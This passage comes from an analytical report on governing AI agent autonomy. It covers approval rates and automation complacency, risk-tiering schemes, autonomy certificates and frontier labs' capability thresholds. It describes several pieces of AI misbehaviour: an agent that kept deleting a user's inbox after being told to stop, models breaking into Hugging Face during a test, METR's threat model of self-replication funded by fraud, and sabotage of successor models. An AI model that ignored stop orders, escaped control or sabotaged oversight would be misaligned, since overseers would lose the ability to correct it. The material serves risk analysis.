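One argument against the ban is lost productivity. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Both figures come from the seller, and teams that adopt a new mode early may ship more anyway. More importantly, a classifier still oversees these agents, and people still review the finished code at companies such as Nuro. The figures are therefore evidence against a ban that uses the broad definition of full autonomy, but are barely relevant to one that uses the narrow definition.

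Mitchell and colleagues respond to a more ambitious version of this objection, that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that if anyone builds such a system, humans should keep some control over it. They are restating their position without addressing whether that control would work.

### How often people approve

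Anthropic's February study shows what people do when they are free to choose how closely to supervise a coding agent. Among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

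Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators shouldn't require human approval for every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anything safer.

But the interruptions are weak evidence that users are monitoring for safety. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the listed reasons was to stop a dangerous action. Anthropic acknowledges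 that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Supervision also seems least common for the most complex tasks. On the public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified tool calls as having human involvement when they had none.

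By August 2026 Anthropic had found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Sixty-two percent of users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw, either by using the bypass mode or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 commands if only three were harmful. To find out whether users catch harmful commands, researchers have to plant some that a careful user would refuse.

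Anthropic arranged such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

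The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier missed. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

This test probably makes people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had little reason to care what a command did. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, nevertheless accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but he points out that the classifier still let 11% of the harmful actions through.

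*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the actions that overreached.

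Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so they had reason to stay alert. A developer who has just approved 50 harmless commands has learned to expect another harmless one. The comparison isn't exact, since refusing an unrequested lounge pass is a matter of taste, unlike refusing a destructive command. Even in a session that lasted minutes, 40% of the unrequested actions still went through.

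### Whether scrutiny declines with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides longer-term evidence from real code reviews. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub in 2025. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

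The agents' code may have improved, since all the main products received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. If it did improve, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it and would have had less to comment on. Other results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, the typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Even so, these reviewers still gave approval less than half the time, far below the 97% for permission prompts.

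Psychologists call this kind of decline automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. People in both conditions noticed failures well when watching the system was their only task. A developer who clicks through approval prompts in the middle of other work is also dividing their attention, and is more likely to miss an agent's errors if the agent is nearly always right.

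Taking over from a machine is harder than approving its next step, because the person must first work out what is going on. Cars at SAE level 3 depend on drivers being able to take over. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator in non-emergency conditions. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control, and their times were longer and varied more when they had been reading a magazine.

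Unlike a car, an agent that stops for approval can wait for a person to respond. If an agent instead keeps working while a person monitors it, someone who looks up after half an hour has to understand its work while it continues. Anthropic observes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. This spares them a stream of prompts, but they may notice an irreversible action too late to stop it.

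### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green's main complaint is that when a rule relies on human oversight that people can't perform, it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors, agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to fix or reject. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was meant to be watching.

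This objection applies fairly well to agents. A company could connect a poorly secured agent to its live systems, put an approval button in front of it, and later point out that an employee clicked the button. The employee might not have felt that anything was wrong. In Yan's experiment, participants gave similarly high ratings for control under all three permission systems, although one system blocked noticeably fewer unrequested actions than the others.

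Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case. A private company has no equivalent of the public review, but it could easily collect the evidence. For example, the firm with the accounts-payable agent could add a few fake invoices to the clerk's queue each month and count how many the clerk catches.

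### When approval works

Human approval appears to lower risk when the person receives few requests, has enough information, has time to judge and can actually refuse. No experiment has tested all four conditions together, but some evidence supports each one.

Anthropic's testers showed that refusals fall as prompts accumulate, so the number of requests matters, but reducing it isn't enough. Yan let some participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but participants approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% when every action needed approval. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the size of the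 difference is uncertain. A company would do better to remove whole classes of request by forbidding the action or making it harmless, and keep human approval for the few requests that need judgement.

People approving an agent's actions need information about the consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems make an action's effects and reversibility clearer, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 202 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, about the same as the 67% of other developers. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also generally looked less closely. Inspecting diffs, which show exactly what changed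 in a file, was an exception, perhaps because a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing if the request is misleading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and other work in which the action that ran differed from the one the user approved. A clerk approving a $12,000 invoice therefore needs to see the destination account, whether it has changed, and where any new account number came from. This information should come from the payment system rather than the agent, which may be working from a forged email.

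The time a reviewer has to judge a case is the time spent examining it, which can be shorter than the time taken to respond. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, a remark reproduced in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025). In Yu and colleagues' study, reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as they gained experience, but they commented less. The extra hours were probably spent in a queue. A clerk with a target for invoices cleared per day also has limited time to examine each one.

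A person's power to refuse an agent's action depends partly on technical enforcement. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing enforced it. Refusal also has to be a realistic choice for the person. A clerk who can reject payments, but gets a complaint from a manager each time a vendor is paid late, will learn to approve them.

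The accounts-payable agent could meet all four conditions. In a month with 40 large invoices, the clerk has about two decisions a day, and the payment system can hold the money until the clerk has checked the account. A coding agent that issues dozens of prompts an hour can't meet even the first. Its users would have to review the plan before the work and the finished changes after it, and rely on a sandbox, limited credentials or a classifier to contain the agent in between.

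## The case for setting a permitted level agent by agent

An amount of autonomy that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another, just as human approval may work for the accounts-payable agent and fail for a coding agent. An unattended agent that makes a mistake while summarising meetings wastes somebody's time, but one that makes a mistake while paying invoices may lose the money for good. This is the main reason to give each agent its own permitted level, the highest autonomy level at which it may run in a given setting, instead of setting one upper limit for all agents. The level would depend on what the agent can damage and how well it has worked so far.

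Zheng and colleagues describe two ExxonMobil systems that run at different levels for this reason. The data-repair system mentioned earlier is capable enough for A4, where nobody approves individual steps, but the company runs it at A3, under supervision, because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could run at A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice. The first system runs at the higher level because staff can check its repairs against reliable data and reverse them. They have no such check on the second system's advice about sizing equipment for an oil well, and they can't undo a wrong choice once the equipment is in the well.

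To choose an agent's level, reviewers at ExxonMobil start at the highest level its capability allows, ask whether the risk is acceptable, and move down a level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the agent needs a redesign. The company can later raise or lower the level without reassessing the agent's capability. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what risk is acceptable, which Zheng and colleagues leave to the company's existing questionnaires.

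### Autonomy certificates

ExxonMobil sets its own levels and checks its own compliance. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that states the maximum level at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

The developer applies with a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. Feng and colleagues modelled this on the safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The outside body then runs private tests. If the results support the autonomy case, the body issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise, the developer must revise the agent or the argument. The certificate is stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

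A certificate covers only the agent that the outside body tested, in the environment the developer described. The developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or changing the environment, though minor updates could go through faster. An agent built on a rented model might need renewal often, because the model can change after the agent passes its tests. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, points out that the provider can make such changes on a schedule its customers don't control.

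A more basic limitation is that the developer proposes the level and the outside body checks only that the agent stays within it. An L4 certificate for the accounts-payable agent would confirm that it stops and asks about large payments, but not that L4 is acceptable for an agent that pays bills. Feng and colleagues give an example of how little a level may reveal about risk. An agent that can earn money entirely alone is L5, and one that can do so once its user clicks "approve" is L4, but they are about equally risky if the approval is a formality.

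Feng and colleagues also suggest including the autonomy case in a wider safety case, which seems a better use for it. If a company argues that its agent is safe because a clerk sees every large payment, it needs good evidence that the agent always asks the clerk first.

It is unclear who would issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues name the UK AI Security Institute, METR and private companies as possible issuers, but describe no existing scheme. The closest comparison they make is to Cloudflare, a web-security company that offers certificates to websites meeting basic configuration requirements. Software can check a website's configuration in seconds, but testing how an agent behaves with its users takes far longer and produces results that are easier to dispute. In the meantime, a company buying an agent could ask the vendor for an autonomy case and have its own security staff test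 the claims.

### Sorting agents into tiers

A company also needs a way to judge how much harm an agent could do in its particular setting. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, propose scoring each agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. These include the agent's autonomy, its authority to act, how many systems it reaches, how far any harm would spread, how long it keeps information in memory, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The scores put the agent in one of three tiers:

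- Tier 1, low risk: every dimension scores 1.
- Tier 2, medium risk: the highest score on any dimension is 2.
- Tier 3, high risk: at least one dimension scores 3, or the agent is L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach, meant to keep a low average from hiding a serious risk. Their sample decision-support tool averages only 1.42, but it goes into Tier 3 because such tools may handle regulated medical or financial data. The framework also has a cut-off at an average of 1.5, but this never affects the tier, because any agent with an average that high must already score 2 or 3 on some dimension.

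Tier 1 agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 calls for measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 calls for third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require board approval before deployment. The tier therefore determines what a company should do before it uses an agent, but doesn't directly set the agent's permitted level.

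The accounts-payable agent belongs in Tier 3 because it can execute transactions and keeps long-term memory, each of which scores 3. It would still be in Tier 3 if its payment limit fell to $50 or rose to $50,000, so ARC can't help the company choose the limit. The tiers may also be too coarse to separate most agents. Of the seven sample profiles that Liu and colleagues score, four are in Tier 3 and none are in Tier 1. Even a coding tool that only suggests the next line is rated medium risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the scoring too restrictive, but reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

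Scores can also depend on who assigns them, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. They give their sample payments agent a 1 for authority to act, the score for an agent that can only read or advise. But they describe such agents as executing payments, and their rubric gives a 3 for full authority over transactions. Correcting the score to 3 would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

### A formula for risk

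Narayanan and Nagaraj use a finer scale. They calculate an agent's risk score, R, from its impact, autonomy and tools:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

- **I, impact**, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst harm that a mistaken or maliciously induced output could cause. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1. One that makes recommendations to a human with consequential authority scores 5, and one that can trade or grant credit without human confirmation scores 10. The head of the business line assigns this number, and the chief risk officer countersigns it.
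- **A, autonomy**, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.
- **T, tool complexity**, is the sum of a weight for each tool. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads external data adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, adds 5. The total can't exceed 20.

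The maximum score is 38. An agent that scores at least 28.5 is in Tier 1, which is the most dangerous tier, unlike in ARC. An agent that scores at least 15.2 but below 28.5 is in Tier 2, and one that scores lower is in Tier 3.

The cap on T prevents a harmless agent from ranking near the top just because it has many tools. One of the 17 invented agents in the paper searches logs and documents with 60 read-only tools. Adding the weights to I × A would give it 32 points, but the formula gives it 9.2. Narayanan and Nagaraj also claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but their proof works only for agents with low impact and autonomy. An agent with I = 7 and A = 3 has 12.6 points before counting tools, and fourteen tools that read internal data would bring it to 15.4 and move it from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

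### Scoring the accounts-payable agent

The accounts-payable agent fits A = 4, which covers agents that escalate exceptions while nobody reviews their routine actions. Its impact score is a matter of judgement, but 7 seems reasonable for an agent that moves real money, provided the payment system enforces the $5,000 limit. Its tools read vendors' emails (1), look up purchase orders (0.5), save notes in memory (2.5) and make payments (5), so T = 9. The score is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 9 = 20.4, which is in Tier 2.

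Suppose the company also lets the agent change vendors' bank details in the payment system. If this is classed as an irreversible tool, the most heavily weighted class, T rises from 9 to 14.

| Version of the agent | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20.4 | 2 |
| Can also change bank details | 7 | 4 | 14 | 22.4 | 2 |
| The same, after someone reassesses impact | 10 | 4 | 14 | 29.6 | 1 |

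The new tool by itself adds only 2 points out of a possible 38, which badly understates the danger. A single forged email could now redirect every later payment to a vendor, including large ones the clerk approved. If the head of accounts realises this and raises the impact score to 10, the agent moves into the top tier. The agent's tier therefore depends mostly on whether a person notices what the new privilege makes possible, which the formula doesn't help them do.

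Some changes to privilege add no tool. If an engineer removed the payment system's $5,000 cap and left the limit only in the agent's instructions, T would stay at 9. Even if someone then raised the impact score to 10, R would be 27.6, still in Tier 2.

### The problem with multiplying ranks

Impact and autonomy scores are ranks. An impact of 10 is worse than an impact of 5, but it needn't be twice as bad, so the product of two such scores has no clear meaning. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined a similar practice, which is to rate hazards on a grid of likelihood and severity. He showed that these grids can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks as the larger.

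The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose two agents each have a single tool, whose actions can't be undone. The dollar amounts and probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Impact score | 10 | 6 |
| Autonomy score | 2 | 5 |
| Cost of a serious mistake | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Chance of one in a year | 1% | 20% |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $10,000 |
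| R | 14 (Tier 3) | 20 (Tier 2) |

Agent X has ten times the expected loss but ends up in the lowest tier. Cox found that risk matrices do worst when more severe hazards tend to be less likely, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Agents may often fit this pattern, because a sensible company gives the least autonomy to those that could do the most damage.

Cox's objection applies to multiplying ranks, and a company can set levels agent by agent without doing that. ARC uses the highest score instead. For an agent that handles money, a company could estimate losses directly. If the accounts-payable agent makes 100 payments at the limit before anyone reconciles them at the end of the week, the company could lose $500,000. A cap on the weekly total would reduce that figure, and managers could decide whether to accept the remaining possible loss.

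### Singapore's risk factors and a case from Dayos

The May version of IMDA's framework drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. It lists factors for an organisation to consider, without scores or cut-offs, and illustrates each factor with a pair of contrasting agents.

The severity of harm depends on factors such as how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its changes are easy to reverse. The likelihood of harm depends partly on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and whether an outside company operates it. Access to external systems affects both, because an agent with such access can leak data or disrupt those systems, and is also more exposed to attack.

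This approach avoids false precision, but two companies could consider the same factors and reach opposite decisions. IMDA also says that some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent, an option that a scoring system can easily obscure.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the enterprise software company Dayos set different levels for different actions by the same agent, which replaced its IT help-desk system. Beforehand, Dayos assessed each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, including password resets, the agent acts once the requesting user confirms its proposal. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample of these cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve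 the fix. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes and anything that alters permissions.

Rating actions this way works for an agent that deserves different levels for different parts of its job. But Dayos seems to have chosen its ratings with accidents in mind more than attacks. It rates password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, which is reasonable if the agent resets the wrong account by mistake. If an impostor asks for the reset, the company can change the password again, but it can't undo whatever the impostor read or copied in the meantime. The agent would also be asking the impostor to confirm the reset.

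### Extending autonomy in stages

An agent's risk is hardest to judge before it has done any work. In May 2026 guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, six cyber agencies from five countries therefore recommend that phased deployment begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. Continuous evaluation then guides each decision to expand or reduce the agent's access. The agencies also suggest automatic rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

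It is less clear how far the phases may go. The same guidance says that organisations should use agents *only* for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and that an agent approved for such tasks must not be able to move into riskier ones by itself. A strict reading would rule out the accounts-payable agent however well it performed. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) put the advice a little differently, recommending that organisations begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope" as confidence and safeguards mature. That wording seems to allow riskier work for an agent that has performed well.

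The company might begin by having the accounts-payable agent prepare payments for the clerk to approve one by one. After a few months, the agent could pay bills of up to $500 without approval, and later up to $5,000. If it paid a forged invoice, it would go back to the first stage.

Withdrawing a failed agent's permission may not be enough, because other agents may depend on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose keeping a map of which agents use one another's output. When an agent fails a test, every agent that depends on it, directly or through others, stops until someone resolves the problem. In their simulation of 17 agents, the failure of a trading agent stopped six others and left ten running. The simulation confirms that the rule works as designed, but its agents were invented, so it can't show whether real companies know their agents' dependencies well enough to draw the map.

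### What a clean record can establish

Extending autonomy in stages relies on an agent's record, and a good record is much better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about attacks. Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays 360 small invoices a month for a year, 4,320 in all, without an error. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,440. Even at that rate, the agent would make about three bad payments a year, which at $5,000 each might be an acceptable cost.

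This calculation depends on next year's invoices resembling last year's, and an attacker would deliberately make them different. If nobody sent the agent a malicious email during the year, the 4,320 payments provide no direct evidence of how it would respond to one. An attacker who finds a message that works can send it many times in a day. Raising the agent's payment limit because of its clean record also makes it a more attractive target.

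An agent with a clean record might still have failed without anyone noticing. In the agencies' example, the hijacked procurement agent left logs that looked normal. A company that counts only the failures it has noticed could give more autonomy to an agent that someone is already exploiting.

Deliberate attacks by testers provide better evidence. The agencies recommend regular exercises of this kind, and Narayanan and Nagaraj would require agents in their top tier to pass prompt-injection tests before leaving the development environment. But even if the accounts-payable agent caught all 50 forged invoices in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 50 emails could expect about three to succeed. A real attacker might also use a trick that the testers hadn't thought of. A company therefore has good reason to limit what a successful attack could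 cost, however well the agent performs in tests.

### Permissions that grow unnoticed

Setting a level for each agent also means keeping that level up to date, which is difficult because an agent's access tends to grow, a problem the agencies call scope creep. In their procurement example, the company grants broad access to avoid friction and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output, so a break-in does more damage than it would have at first.

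Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, but this works only if somebody notices the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj would automate some of this monitoring. Their system scans each agent's configuration files on a schedule and after every edit. It records the model, tools and a digital fingerprint of the instructions, and an agent without a valid record can't run. The scan would catch a new tool for editing bank details, but it would probably miss an engineer removing the $5,000 cap, because that setting is in the payment system and not in the agent's files.

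The possible damage can also grow when nobody changes a permission. If the company expanded and received 1,200 invoices a month instead of 400, the most the agent could pay out without a clerk's review would rise from $2 million to $6 million, even though its tools and the limit on each payment stayed the same.

One remedy is to give every permitted level an expiry date. The head of accounts might have to renew the agent's $5,000 limit every six months, after reviewing its current access, payment volume and recent test results. If nobody renewed it, the payment system would send every invoice to the clerk again, and the backlog would soon prompt someone to do the review.

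## The case for thresholds on dangerous capabilities

Setting an autonomy level for each agent works only if the organisation running it notices what the agent can access. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have also set capability thresholds, which depend less on their customers. These thresholds are dangerous abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt once a model has them, and they apply to the model itself, whatever product uses it.

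### Why the threshold belongs to the model

Developers have far larger harms in mind than a stolen payment. Anthropic's voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, every product built on it has that ability unless safeguards block it, and safeguards can fail. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safeguards. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it with no approval step or spending cap.

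The developer can also act before any customer sees the model. Anthropic thinks that in the near term, a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) is most likely to commit sabotage inside an AI company. Customers can't set a permitted autonomy level for an agent working there, and it could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

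But a model's abilities are harder to measure than this argument suggests, because they depend on the software around it and on how hard people try to draw them out. Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations under its first policy left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or picking the best of several attempts. A developer has to estimate what the most skilled user could get the model to do, including with tools that don't exist yet.

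Capability thresholds also don't cover most everyday harm. The accounts-payable agent could send $5,000 to a fraudster while running on a model far below any developer's threshold.

### From a harm to a safeguard

To set a capability threshold, a developer works through five steps:

1. Describe a way in which a model could cause severe harm.
2. Identify the abilities the model would need.
3. Build tests for those abilities.
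4. Choose the result that counts as crossing the threshold.
5. Decide which safeguards must then be in place.

Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, shows how difficult the fourth step can be. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a model that gets out of its developer's control, perhaps because someone steals the weights. The model makes money, for instance through online fraud, and uses it to rent computers and run more copies of itself. PulseAugur's automated summary of the post, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, reports METR's view that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of these copies.

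The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built tests for this scenario. Its *RepliBench* (2025) covers four abilities: obtaining money and other resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, setting up on new computers, and staying there. AISI wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. It did the same on the hardest version of nine families. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks or keep copies running reliably. AISI concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replication.

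Those models are now old. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that the best models of summer 2025 had a success rate of about 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. The tests were controlled and measured skills separately, with no security team trying to stop the model.

It isn't obvious what score should count as crossing the threshold. A model that succeeds on about 7% of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That may be enough if the model can retry unnoticed, but not if its first failure alerts the developer. The model also has to use all four abilities successfully in sequence. With a 60% chance at each, it would complete the sequence 13% of the time, although ten independent attempts would raise its chance of at least one success to 75%.

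Developers have mostly not set a numerical threshold for replication. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic changed it to a "checkpoint", which prompts further evaluation and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. The company had decided that replication at the levels it first considered didn't justify its next set of safeguards, called ASL-3. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists replication and long-range autonomy among the areas for which the company is still developing threat models and tests. METR also gave a specific replication threshold lower priority than measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

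There is a reasonable case for this retreat. A model that can copy itself will do serious damage only if its own goals or a person lead it to do so, and if the copies have some way to cause that damage. But one of the most carefully tested autonomy-related abilities now no longer triggers a fixed set of safeguards at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The thresholds now in force

The autonomy-related thresholds that developers kept mostly concern AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that models could improve their successors faster than people can test and secure them. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

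| Developer and threshold | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on a model that has wide access to sensitive assets and enough skill at subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading towards a catastrophe | Anthropic reports on the model's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports |
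| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | The model can fully automate AI research, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind: machine-learning R&D | The model has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate any Google AI research team's work at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before external launch or large-scale internal use |
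| Google DeepMind: instrumental reasoning | The model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out its undermining human control | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, at least at first |

Anthropic's first threshold depends only partly on capability. It also depends on how much people rely on the model and what they let it access, so the same model could be above the threshold inside an AI company and below it in a firm that uses it to summarise meetings. Anthropic acknowledges this by heading the list "capability or usage" thresholds.

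The consequences also differ. OpenAI's framework makes safeguards a condition of going ahead, while Anthropic's plans for itself describe work it expects to do as it goes ahead. Anthropic has a separate, more demanding list of measures for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to meet alone. One of these is a strong argument that even a developer's own most privileged employees couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe.

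### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise more. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and checking that the model didn't need stronger ones. The company described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The February 2026 rewrite removed that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but its own protections are worse than theirs.

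Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. The argument has some force, but it would justify almost any company in continuing, since each can point out that others are continuing.

The conditions will also rarely be met. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore rarely be confident that nobody was close behind, and it would need inside knowledge of its rivals to be confident that their safeguards were strong. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, policy advocate Nathan Calvin gives the abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow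 or stop as one of his reasons for doubting the company.

Anthropic remains free to pause. In November 2026, it moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from that month to January to meet a higher safety and security standard. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is decent evidence that the company will accept some commercial cost for safety, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a delay might set it back a year, which is the situation a binding promise would cover.

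*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would bind competitors too, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to Mathur, regulators could also block training or internal deployment when they judged the risk unacceptable. These measures would address the competition problem, at least within one country, and take the final decision away from the company that stands to profit.

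### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's automated-R&D threshold has already had a difficult test. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

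The doubled pace must exceed both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, when it clarified that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

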